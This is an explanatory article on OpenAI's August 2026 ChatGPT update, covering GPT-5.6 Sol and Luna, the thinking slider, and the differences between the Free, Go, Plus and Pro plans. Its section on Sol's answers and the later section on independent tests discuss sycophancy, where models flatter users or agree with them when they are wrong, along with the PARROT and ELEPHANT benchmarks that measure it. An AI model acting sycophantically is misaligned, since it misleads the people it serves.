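# GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT Plus and Pro: the August 2026 update and the split between paid and free plans

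## What did OpenAI announce on 6 August 2026, and what came before it?

OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, runs ChatGPT, a chatbot that by its own count a billion people use every week. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT's ordinary conversations and announced the changes in a post, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Subscribers to the two more expensive consumer plans, Plus and Pro, received a version of the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, retuned for conversation, and a slider that sets how much the model reasons before it answers. Users of the Free plan and of Go, the cheapest paid plan, would get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as their default, along with unlimited text chats.

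OpenAI had released Sol and Luna to the public four weeks before the August update, and Plus and Pro subscribers could already use Sol in conversation if they asked for a longer, more considered answer. The update changed the model behind the quick answer, which people get when they type a question without changing any settings. Until then, Free users and Pro subscribers who wanted a quick answer both started with GPT-5.5 Instant. Afterwards, subscribers got their quick answers from Sol, and Free users got theirs from Luna.

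### The GPT-5.6 generation

GPT-5.6 is a generation of three language models, which are AI systems that produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the models' safety and capability tests, describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient.

In the new naming scheme, the number gives the generation, and Sol, Terra and Luna are capability levels that OpenAI intends to keep across generations and update separately. Earlier ChatGPT models had names that described their behaviour, such as GPT-5.5 Instant, Thinking and Pro. Some of the old words remain as settings, which can cause confusion. For example, "Instant" was part of a model's name in July, and since August it has also been the lowest position on the Plus and Pro slider.

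OpenAI's prices for software developers give a rough idea of how far apart the three models are. Developers connect their programs to the models through an interface called an API and pay by the token, a fragment of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. Sol costs $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million tokens of output. Terra costs $2.50 and $15, and Luna costs $1 and $6, a fifth of Sol's prices. These are list prices, not OpenAI's running costs, and ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat monthly fee instead.

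OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in two steps, starting on 26 June with a limited preview, described in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Only a small group of trusted partners took part, through the API and Codex, OpenAI's software development tool. The US government had asked for the restriction after OpenAI showed it the models' capabilities, and OpenAI told the government who the partners were. OpenAI agreed with some reluctance, writing that this sort of access process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable procedure for future releases. As background, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the growing power of the latest models had led the Trump administration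 to rethink its hands-off approach.

The general release followed on 9 July, less than two weeks later. OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026), that the models would reach ChatGPT, Codex and the API worldwide over the next 24 hours.

### Chat, Work and Codex

On the same day, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, and from then on ChatGPT had the three parts described in OpenAI's changelog, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Chat is the familiar conversation. Work is an agent, a system that carries out a longer task in many steps. It can turn material from a user's connected apps and files into a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation, while the user follows its progress and approves important actions. Codex is for writing and reviewing software. Work and Codex are less distinct than their names suggest, since Work is built on Codex, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6* explains,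 and OpenAI had already begun to extend Codex beyond programming.

A new desktop app put all three side by side. A week later, on 16 July, OpenAI rearranged the app so that users first choose between ChatGPT and Codex. Those who choose ChatGPT then choose between Chat and Work.

This division matters because the August update applies only to Chat. OpenAI left Work and Codex on the models it had released in July because it had optimised the new Sol for everyday conversation. Since 6 August, the names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna have therefore each referred to two different models. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), distinguishes them by month. A Plus subscriber who asks a question in Chat gets the August version of Sol, but if they select Sol in Work to process a spreadsheet, they get the July version. Test results for one version may not hold for the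 other.

Terra, the middle model, is not available in Chat. Subscribers can select it in Work and Codex, and developers can call it through the API.

### The plans and their prices

OpenAI offers individuals four ChatGPT plans: Free, Go, Plus and Pro. In the United States, Go costs $8 a month, Plus costs $20, and Pro costs $100 or $200 depending on how much usage the subscriber wants. Organisations buy separate plans, mainly Business and Enterprise.

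Go is the newest of the four plans. OpenAI introduced it in India in August 2025 as a low-cost subscription and extended it to 170 more countries before opening it everywhere, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*. Pro originally cost $200, and OpenAI added a $100 version after heavy users, especially developers, asked for something between Plus and the full Pro price, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*.

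The August announcement changed models and usage limits. It doesn't list plan prices, but evidence from before and after it suggests they stayed the same. An OpenAI help page from June lists Plus at $20 and the cheaper Pro option at $100. The release notes for 9 September still list Pro at $100 and $200. Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro*, a buyer's guide from October, lists Go at $8, the same price OpenAI charged at the plan's worldwide launch. The evidence for Plus is slightly weaker because it consists of the June page and the absence of any price change in the summer release notes.

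Pro did change in the autumn, for separate reasons. OpenAI added a $500 version, and on 29 September it reopened the $200 version to new subscribers with a smaller usage allowance. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* confirms that the price of that version remained $200.

### Who could use Sol before August

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.5 Instant to all users as ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, according to iClarified's same-day report, *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT With Improved Accuracy and Memory Controls* (2026). OpenAI revised it on 24 June, mainly to make it better at advice, planning and shopping questions. The August models replaced this June version.

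Every plan had the same default model, but the June version of the help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* shows large differences in what else each plan offered. ChatGPT could pass a difficult request from Instant to GPT-5.5 Thinking, a slower model that reasons for longer. Plus subscribers could also pick Thinking themselves, and Go subscribers could switch it on for a few messages at a time. GPT-5.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, was for Pro subscribers and organisations. Free users had a limited allowance of GPT-5.5, and the release notes describe a smaller fallback model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, for people who ran out.

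The release of 9 July replaced only part of this. According to OpenAI's launch post, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got Sol in Chat "through medium and higher effort settings", and Pro and Enterprise users could also choose Sol Pro, a version for the hardest tasks. Quick answers stayed with GPT-5.5 Instant. The August system card supports this, since OpenAI writes there that the new Sol and Luna "will replace GPT-5.5 Instant" and treats that model's June revision as the previous production model in ChatGPT. Subscribers had therefore been using Sol for their harder questions for four weeks before the August update, which gave them a different version of it and extended its use to easy questions.

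Free and Go users did receive a GPT-5.6 model in July. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026) summed up the release as Sol for Plus and the plans above it, and Terra for Free and Go, but OpenAI offered Terra to Free and Go users only in Work and Codex. Neither plan could use Work on the web or on phones, though Thurrott noted that people on the free plan could reach it through the desktop app. In Chat, where most people use ChatGPT, Free and Go users had no GPT-5.6 model until August.

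| Plan | US price per month | Sol in Chat, 9 July to 5 August | Quick answers, 9 July to 5 August | Quick answers after the August rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Go | $8 | No | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Plus | $20 | Yes, at medium effort and above | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | Yes, at medium effort and above, plus Sol Pro | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) |

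### The rollout in August

OpenAI staggered the changes over about ten days. Plus and Pro subscribers could use the updated Sol and the slider on the web, phones and desktop from Thursday 6 August. OpenAI said Luna would become the default for Free and Go users "this week", which would mean by Sunday 9 August. Unlimited text chats were due the week after, along with the Think button, which gives Luna more time to reason about a hard question. The release notes list Think on the web for Free and Go on Friday 14 August, so the button arrived on schedule there.

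The other two dates are harder to determine because the release notes have no separate entry for the day Luna became the default or the day the text limits ended. By November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed unlimited everyday text chats as a current feature of both plans. The same help page calls Luna the default in one paragraph and says it "is becoming the default" in another, which looks like wording left over from August.

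"Unlimited" covers typed conversation. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reported that Think was also unlimited in text-only chats, while files, images and voice kept their own limits. OpenAI also reserved the right to step in against abuse.

The new button for deeper reasoning on the free plan runs Luna for longer and does not switch to a larger model. According to OpenAI's help page, Free and Go users have no access to Sol, in Think or anywhere else in ChatGPT. Some readers thought the announcement gave free users Sol, which is understandable because the post has Sol in its title, promises wider access to OpenAI's "latest models", and introduces the button. Free users still had no access to Sol in November, by which time GPT-6 was replacing it as the default for paying users and Sol had become a menu option for them.

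Go subscribers pay $8 a month but get the same Chat model as Free users, so the split is not exactly between paid and free plans. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* page promoted Go largely on quantity, with more access to GPT-5.5 Instant, more messages, more uploads, more images and a longer memory than Free. The first two advantages mostly disappeared once both plans had unlimited text chats with Luna.

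## How did GPT-5.6 Sol's answers change?

OpenAI says it changed Sol's conversational answers in four ways. The model should answer the question at the start, fit the amount of detail to what the user asked, use less formatting, and correct the user when agreement wouldn't help. OpenAI illustrated the first three changes with a single example in its announcement and gave no example of the fourth. It hasn't said what training produced the changes.

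Sol is meant to answer quick questions directly, with the necessary context, and to give fuller answers for planning, research or writing while keeping the main recommendation easy to find. The health tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) roughly match this aim. Sol's answers were shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of questions and slightly longer on a fourth, which covers clinicians' work.

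Formatting here means the headings, bullet points and bold type that chatbots add to their text. A list is useful for a recipe, but it can make a two-sentence answer look too formal.

The promised corrections address sycophancy, a known tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them even when the user is wrong. For example, if someone asks for help with a letter of complaint and has the legal deadline wrong, a sycophantic model improves the prose without mentioning the mistake. OpenAI wrote that Sol "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", which leaves the model to judge when that is. The company published no measurement of how often Sol gets this right. Its figures on factual errors don't measure this either, because a model can give the correct date when asked and still accept a wrong one when a user insists on it.

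### The ride to Ocean Beach

In OpenAI's example, a user in San Francisco asks whether they can cycle after work from the Mission, an inland neighbourhood, to Ocean Beach on the Pacific coast "without getting soaked". After the first reply, the user adds that they are leaving around 5:30. OpenAI published both models' answers in full.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Probably yes" | "Yes", the rider should stay dry |
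| Length of first answer | About 177 words | About 70 words, plus a weather widget |
| Length of follow-up | About 166 words | About 50 words |
| Layout | Bulleted lists between paragraphs | Short paragraphs |
| Wind, first answer | Gusts of 20–25 mph | 10–20 mph, perhaps with stronger gusts |
| Temperature | Figures in both answers | No figures in the text; "cooler coastal air" in the follow-up |
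| Fog and damp | In both answers | Absent |
| Beach hazard warning | In the first answer | Absent |

OpenAI called Sol's answer stronger because it "answers the real question first", identifies wind as the main issue and keeps only the details the rider needs. But GPT-5.5 Instant also answers the question first. The openings differ mainly in confidence, with "probably" in one and a plain "yes" in the other.

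Sol identifies wind as the bigger factor in the third sentence of its answer. GPT-5.5 Instant lists wind second, with a remark that it is more likely to slow the rider down than get them wet, and identifies it as the bigger factor only in the follow-up.

The difference in length is much clearer. Sol uses about 120 words across both turns, while GPT-5.5 Instant uses about 343. Sol's first answer spends 20 words offering to watch the forecast and send an alert if rain appears, which the rider hadn't asked for, so it could have been even shorter.

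Sol's answer leaves out the temperature at both ends of the ride, but few cyclists need it, and the widget may show it anyway. The omission of fog matters more because the question was about getting wet. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer included a warning that mist or sea spray could leave a cotton shirt clammy by the end of the ride, but Sol's text includes neither.

Sol also omits the Beach Hazards Statement, an official warning that was in force because of high surf and rip currents. GPT-5.5 Instant mentioned it in case the rider planned to stay at the beach. An answer about rain can reasonably leave it out, but someone who cycles to a beach may well go into the water, and for that person the warning would be the most important sentence in the reply. Whether a detail can safely be cut depends on what the user does next, and some omissions are more harmful than others. GPT-5.5 Instant also dropped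 the warning from its own follow-up.

Sol is at its best in the follow-up. When told about the 5:30 departure, GPT-5.5 Instant covers rain, temperature and wind again, adds fog, divides the ride into two legs and ends with a note about the trip home. Sol gives a 0% chance of rain through the evening and repeats its advice to bring a light windbreaker. OpenAI praised Sol for updating the recommendation, but the recommendation didn't change, and the improvement is that the rider doesn't have to read the forecast twice.

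One example chosen by the company that sells the product is weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how it picked this question or how many others it tried, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The question is also easy, because a single fact more or less settles it, and the user holds no mistaken belief. The exchange therefore can't show how Sol handles long planning tasks or whether it corrects people.

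### Earlier promises of restraint

OpenAI had made similar promises about formatting three times in the previous ten weeks or so. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reports that the first, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, was meant to produce more natural answers with fewer long bulleted lists. The update probably dates from around 28 May, when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.5, because the article covers both. On 24 June, OpenAI revised the model again and described its formatting as "less templated", with "greater creativity alongside better restraint". On 6 July, it said that the smaller fallback model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, avoided "overly structured responses".

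In the bicycle example, OpenAI labels the older model only as GPT-5.5 Instant. If this was the June version, which OpenAI used for safety comparisons in the system card, the bulleted answers came from a model it had already revised twice to format less. Those revisions may have had a limited effect on this kind of question, or OpenAI may have been improving the model gradually. It published no measurements of formatting that would show which explanation is correct.

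With the June update, OpenAI also wanted the model to identify the goal behind a question, remember context over several turns, and meet all the conditions in a complicated request. When users "push back on an answer", OpenAI wanted the model to adapt instead of repeating its original approach.

That last aim is in slight tension with the August promise of corrections, though the two are compatible in principle. A user who rejects a restaurant because it costs too much has given the model new information, while a user who insists on a wrong date has not. But a model that learns to give way in the first case may also give way in the second. The August wording seems to guard against this, though OpenAI didn't present it that way.

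### One name for two models

Work and Codex kept the July version of Sol, so subscribers who move a task there from Chat lose the August changes to length, formatting and corrections. Differences in the answers may come from the version, the thinking level or the tools available in Work. Users who compare answers or report a fault need to say which part of ChatGPT they were using.

OpenAI has published very little on how July Sol and August Sol differ. The bicycle example compares August Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, so it doesn't show how answers would change for subscribers who were already using July Sol for harder questions. In the system card, OpenAI directly compares the July and August versions in only one table, on how safely they respond to dangerous biology requests, and describes the results as on par. It also states that August Sol has "similar capabilities to July release across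 several intelligence evaluations", but doesn't name the evaluations or give the scores.

This makes the July benchmark results hard to apply to Chat. At the July launch, OpenAI reported that Sol had scored 80 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which measures how well AI agents write software in real codebases. The score was a record at the time, 2.8 points above Anthropic's Fable 5. The July version achieved it as a coding agent at maximum reasoning. The score is a reasonable guide to Codex, and August Sol might come close under the same conditions if the two versions are similar in capability. It is a less useful guide to quick replies in Chat, which come from the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI says that setting accounts for "the vast majority of usage".

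On its help page for choosing a model in ChatGPT, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as designed for complex work in areas such as coding, research and cybersecurity. This can add to the confusion, because the description fits the July version better than the one OpenAI had "optimized for everyday chats".

OpenAI continued the practice with a later generation in November, when it began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for the Chat tab (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). It advertised improvements in image understanding, following instructions and web research.

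### Independent tests and user reactions

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of August Sol's tone, brevity or flattery between August and November 2026, and OpenAI's system card contains no such test. Press coverage mostly repeated the company's description. Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT's latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026) retold the bicycle example, and 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT with a smarter GPT-5.6 Sol and unlimited free chats* quoted the claims about focused answers. Neither outlet tried the model on other questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* mentions its own testing, but on the difference in quality between plans, and gives no details of the method.

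*PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) tests for sycophancy by putting the same question to a model twice, once neutrally and once with a false answer asserted by someone who claims authority. The drop in accuracy between the two shows how far the model gives in to pressure. The paper also measures how the model's confidence shifts from the correct answer towards the false one. This test would check OpenAI's promise of corrections fairly directly.

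Flattery can also be less obvious than agreement on a fact. Cheng, Yu and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure what they call social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's flattering image of themselves, for example by assuring someone they behaved well in a quarrel when they didn't. They found high rates in all 11 models they tested. A model could do well on PARROT and badly on ELEPHANT, so a serious test of Sol would need both kinds of question.

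The Chat-only release may explain why nobody ran such tests. Researchers usually send their prompts through the API, and August Sol wasn't available there. They would have had to enter the questions in ChatGPT, which doesn't show the probabilities that PARROT uses to measure confidence.

Repeating OpenAI's comparison with the older model also soon became impractical. OpenAI set 14 October as the date for removing GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex, according to Дорошенко's article *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу* on the Ukrainian technology site gagadget.

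Users' complaints about Sol on OpenAI's community forum were mainly about reliability. In *August 22nd chatgpt thinking for 5.6 regression, files upload and conversation issues*, a user reported that the model became unreliable with long prompts and attached files from 19 or 20 August, and that people who asked only short questions might not notice. In *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a Plus subscriber described similar trouble at the High and Extra High thinking levels. One user in that thread teased another for writing "that distinction matters", apparently taking the phrase as a sign that ChatGPT had written the post.

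Another paying user reported in *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems* that Sol's behaviour in Chat changed suddenly around 31 August. OpenAI's support staff confirmed an outage around then, but the user said the problems outlasted it. These few accounts come from people who went to a forum because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common the faults were. Some of the faults may also have come from the ChatGPT service rather than the model itself.

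By late November, some users had grown attached to GPT-5.6. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 23 December and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default, users protested on X, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans called the replacement inferior. These reactions are better evidence of affection for the model than of any particular quality in its answers, because the people who post about a retirement are mostly those who mind it, and praise for "GPT-5.6" could refer to either version of Sol.

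## How does the thinking slider work, and who gets which level?

The slider sets how much reasoning ChatGPT does before it answers. A reasoning model can first write a working draft, mostly hidden from the user, in which it splits a problem into steps, tries an approach, and starts again if it finds a mistake. At the lowest thinking level, the model writes little or no draft and answers almost at once, while at a high level the draft may be many times longer than the answer.

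The user pays for this in waiting time. Answers at the higher levels also count towards an allowance that depends on the plan.

Reasoning for longer is different from using a bigger model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, loosely matches the choice between Sol, Terra and Luna to the computing power used in training, and the effort settings to the computing power used when the model answers. Extra time lets a model recheck a long calculation, but it doesn't give the model a rule it never learned.

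The benefit of extra reasoning also shrinks as the level rises. Philipp Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* compares 22 configurations on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, and finds that Sol's gains slow after High. OpenAI's launch figures show a similar pattern. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Sol beat Anthropic's Fable 5 by 13.1 points at its best and by 11.4 points at medium reasoning, so reasoning beyond medium added 1.7 points. These results are for the July version, so they are only a rough guide to the slider.

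### From two models to one

Before the August 2026 update, switching from a quick answer to a more considered one usually meant changing models. This arrangement dates from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced three modes called Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to Novyny.LIVE's *ChatGPT 5 gets major upgrade with 3 new response modes*. Auto set the amount of reasoning for each question, and the site expected most people to keep using it.

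OpenAI then gave paying users a toggle for thinking time, at first only on the web, as TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers* reported. By early June 2026 the toggle had four settings, Light, Standard, Extended and Heavy, and Plus subscribers could use the middle two. On 10 June, OpenAI combined the model menu and the toggle into a single list. Standard became Medium, Extended became High, Heavy became Extra High, and Light disappeared. The slider, introduced two months later, uses these new names.

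Subscribers kept automatic switching from Instant to Thinking throughout, and they could turn it off in the settings. Free and Go users lost it when GPT-5.2 Instant was their default model. OpenAI said it was removing the switching "to maximise choice", according to Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. OpenAI's June 2026 help page describes automatic switching without limiting it to paid plans, so Free and Go users may have got it back for a while.

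Sol became the model for Medium and the levels above it in July, but some users didn't notice. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained that their allowance was going quickly and that OpenAI had moved them to its most expensive model without warning. A reply confirmed the change, but not that Sol used up the allowance any faster.

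The August update completed the change by switching Instant to Sol too. A single model can cover all these levels because OpenAI's software tells it how much to reason through a setting sent with each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a reference page for developers, lists six values for this setting, from "none" to "max". The page covers the API version, not the one in Chat, but the principle is the same.

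OpenAI says it made the change for consistency. Two separately trained models can differ in answer length, formatting and warmth, so a conversation that moved from Instant to Thinking could change style halfway through. OpenAI wanted a higher level to feel like the same model taking more time, not like "a different model with its own tone or style". This is plausible, but a model can still write differently after long reasoning, and OpenAI published no comparison of tone across the levels. The argument is also weaker for the top position, Pro, because it runs a separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

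OpenAI announced Sol as the model for both quick answers and deeper reasoning, and 9to5Mac reported the same. Ravi Teja KNTS wrote in an early report, *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats*, that the lowest setting, Instant, still ran on GPT-5.5 Instant. KNTS was working partly from an OpenAI help page that seems to have still described the July arrangement.

### Using the slider

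Before sending a question, a subscriber opens the slider from a speedometer icon in the app's toolbar and drags it to a level, according to Android Authority. The slider has five levels, but Plus subscribers can use only the first three.

| Thinking level | OpenAI's description | Model after the August update | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | Fast responses for everyday questions | Sol | Yes | Yes |
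| Medium | Standard thinking | Sol | Yes | Yes |
| High | Extended thinking | Sol | Yes | Yes |
| Extra High | The highest level before Pro | Sol | No | Yes |
| Pro | Difficult tasks and longer-running work | Sol Pro | No | Yes |

Free and Go users have the Think button instead of the slider.

OpenAI's help page of late November describes the division between Plus and Pro, which already applied in August. KNTS wrote that month that Extra High was only for higher plans, and Chatbase's *GPT-5.6 Sol (2026)* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chatbots, cites OpenAI's documentation for the same split. The June list had also reserved Extra High and the Pro options for Pro subscribers. Some of the August coverage was less clear. Android Authority introduced the slider as a feature for Plus and Pro and listed all five levels without mentioning that Plus lacks two of them.

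The labels "standard thinking" and "extended thinking" don't help much with choosing a level. In its announcement, OpenAI recommended the low end for everyday questions and higher settings for planning, research, writing, coding and decisions that need more thought. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits*, OpenAI employee Vaibhav Srivastav recommended Medium for planning and analysis, and the two levels above it for complex, multi-step work or "careful verification". Srivastav advised starting low and going higher only when needed.

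Srivastav's "max" and "ultra" levels exist only outside Chat, in Work and Codex. "Max" gives the model even more time than Extra High, and "ultra" divides a task among several agents that work in parallel. These names add to what Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) called "a jumble of new model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers".

Plus subscribers probably lose little by not having Extra High. OpenAI advises developers to use the equivalent setting only when their own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the delay and cost. Dubach's results also suggest most of the improvement is already present at High. Losing Sol Pro may matter more to people with very hard problems, though few everyday questions need it.

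The slider appears to stay where the user leaves it. When GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 as the default in October, OpenAI carried people's choices over at the same level. Someone who moves to High for a difficult question and forgets to move back will wait longer for simple answers and use up their allowance on them. In June, OpenAI gave paying users a way to avoid this on phones by holding down the send button to choose a setting for one message. TechRadar's *I found a hidden ChatGPT setting* recommended it for people who want a different level for each prompt. Since 9 September, the same controls have applied to ChatGPT Voice when it has to search or reason through a harder question.

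### The end of automatic switching

The slider and automatic switching coexisted for about five weeks. KNTS reported that ChatGPT could still move a question from Instant to Medium when the question needed more reasoning, and Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model* (2026) also described automatic scaling as an option. On 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide and removed the related "Higher intelligence" setting from the web version for these plans. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety reasons.

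Since then, a Plus or Pro subscriber who leaves the slider on Instant gets an Instant answer to an ordinary question, even a difficult one. Typing "think harder" or "think deeply" doesn't change the level either, according to OpenAI's help page from October. The September notice doesn't mention typed requests, so it's unclear exactly when this rule began. It probably began with the same change, because a typed request could raise the level only while ChatGPT could switch levels by itself. Typing those words may still produce a longer or more careful answer at the same level.

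By late November, OpenAI had dropped both statements from the help page. The page still directed Plus and Pro subscribers to the model picker to choose how much ChatGPT thinks, and it didn't mention a return of automatic switching for them, so the behaviour had probably stayed the same.

The change also affected allowances. When ChatGPT moved a question up from Instant by itself, the answer didn't count towards the limit on manually chosen thinking. Subscribers now have to choose a higher level themselves, which uses their allowance even for questions that might not have counted before. They are more likely to notice if they come close to their limit.

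If a subscriber reaches a thinking limit, ChatGPT may continue the conversation with another available model. It shows when the allowance resets if it has that information, and the subscriber can wait or choose something else. OpenAI's help page doesn't name the replacement model for Plus. On the $200 Pro plan, according to the same page, subscribers who used up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance in the autumn moved automatically to GPT-5.6 at Medium. Anyone in the middle of an important task should check which model is answering after they hit a limit.

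### The Think button

Free and Go users have a single extra option, the Think button, instead of a range of thinking levels. They can't set how long Luna works on a question, and the button never switches them to Sol.

The Decoder's main criticism in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* was this limit, because free users once had some access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. Extra time can help Luna with problems it can solve but would otherwise answer too quickly, though it helps less when the model is too small for the problem.

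For Go subscribers, the button replaced the allowance they had in June of up to ten GPT-5.5 Thinking messages every five hours. In OpenAI's July results, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8 on the Artificial Analysis index and Luna scored 51.2, although Luna nearly matched GPT-5.5's best performance in some tests of professional work at less than half the estimated cost. Go subscribers seem to have gained much freer use of thinking, but with a slightly weaker model. Many of them will prefer that, but someone who used the ten messages for their hardest questions may not.

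### One tax question on three plans

Suppose three people in the United States have each sold a house that they lived in for some years and then rented out, and each asks ChatGPT how much of the profit is taxable. The answer depends on when they lived there and how much depreciation they claimed against the rent, and the model has to apply several rules in the right order.

The Free user gets a quick answer from Luna. They can press Think, and should for this question, because a rushed answer could easily miss one of the rules. If the result still looks doubtful, they can ask Luna to check it, but they can't use a larger model without paying.

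The Plus user can ask Sol at Instant, Medium or High. Srivastav would advise starting low, but that works best when the user can recognise a poor answer, and many people can't do that with tax. High is a sensible choice here, despite the longer wait, because the calculation has several steps and a mistake could be expensive.

The Pro user can also choose Extra High or Sol Pro. These may add little beyond High for one house sale with ordinary dates, but they make more sense if the sale involves a divorce, an inheritance or a business that used part of the building. Even at a higher level, if any of the three users leaves out the dates and the depreciation, the model has to ask for them or guess.

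A subscriber who never moves the slider gives up part of what they pay for. A Free user who presses Think could get an answer about as good as a Plus user gets on Instant. In Dubach's comparison, Sol scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort, and OpenAI reported 51.2 for Luna. This is weak evidence because the scores may come from different versions of the index and both describe the July models. OpenAI also hasn't said how much reasoning the Think button adds.

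### Control without a safety net

The slider is an improvement for people who use it, because they can decide when an answer is worth waiting for, and changing the level no longer changes the model until they reach Pro. The Decoder doubted its value to everyone else, noting that users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher and arguing that more controls don't make ChatGPT better. In June, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant its most-used model in ChatGPT, which partly supports this objection, but the model's users included people on the Free plan, who had no model menu.

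Automatic switching helped people who didn't know that their question was hard. The house seller who thinks their question is simple has no reason to touch the slider, yet they are the person who most needs ChatGPT to think longer. ChatGPT could also misjudge a question or make someone wait for an answer they wanted quickly. OpenAI hasn't published how often it switched or how much the answers improved, so we don't know how much losing it matters. The loss is smaller than it would have been in July, because Instant now runs on Sol instead of GPT-5.5 Instant.

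But removing the feature didn't give subscribers more control, because they could already turn it off and had been able to use the slider alongside it since August. OpenAI gave no reason for the removal in its September notice, and it still lets Business customers choose to have ChatGPT add thinking while Instant is selected. If Plus and Pro subscribers had the same setting, they could still use the slider, and those who don't want to choose a level would have kept some protection.

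## What do Plus and Pro include that Free and Go do not?

In August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers had Sol in Chat, access to Work on the web and on their phones, a choice of three models in Codex, and ad-free use, none of which came with Free or Go. Free and Go users did get unlimited text chats, which OpenAI didn't promise to subscribers in the same announcement. Someone who only typed questions would therefore get a larger model for $20 a month but no additional messages.

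Each cell below gives the date of the OpenAI notice or page it is based on. Cells marked "Jun" come from the company's June pricing page, which predates GPT-5.6, so those allowances may have changed by August. "No figure" means OpenAI gave no number on that date. Deep research is a tool that searches many sources and writes up the findings, and GPT-Live-1 is the model used for spoken conversations.

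| August 2026 | Free | Go | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in Chat | Luna (6 Aug) | Luna (6 Aug) | Sol (6 Aug) | Sol (6 Aug) and Sol Pro (9 Jul) |
| Text chats | Unlimited, with abuse safeguards (6 Aug) | Unlimited, with abuse safeguards (6 Aug) | No figure for Sol (6 Aug) | No figure for Sol (6 Aug) |
| File uploads | Limited, no figure (6 Aug) | Limited, no figure (6 Aug); more than Free (Jun) | More than Go, no figure (Jun) | Unlimited, with abuse safeguards (Jun) |
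| Image creation | Limited, no figure (6 Aug); slower (Jun) | Limited, no figure (6 Aug); more than Free (Jun) | "More complex and accurate" images, no figure (Jun) | Unlimited and faster (Jun) |
| Voice | GPT-Live-1 mini, no figure (8 Jul) | GPT-Live-1, no figure (8 Jul) | GPT-Live-1, no figure (8 Jul) | GPT-Live-1, no figure (8 Jul) |
| Deep research | Limited, no figure (Jun) | No increase over Free listed (Jun) | Expanded, no figure (Jun) | Maximum, no figure (Jun) |
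| Work | Desktop app only (16 Jul) | Desktop app only (16 Jul) | Web, phone and desktop (9 Jul) | Web, phone and desktop (9 Jul) |
| GPT-5.6 models in Codex | Terra (9 Jul) | Terra (9 Jul) | Sol, Terra and Luna (9 Jul) | Sol, Terra and Luna (9 Jul) |
| Advertising | Possible (4 Jun) | Possible (4 Jun) | None (4 Jun) | None (4 Jun) |

### Text limits before and after the update

In June, OpenAI gave Free users a changing allowance of GPT-5.5 messages for each five-hour window. The allowance could depend on the user's market, the state of the system, abuse prevention and the user's previous use of ChatGPT.

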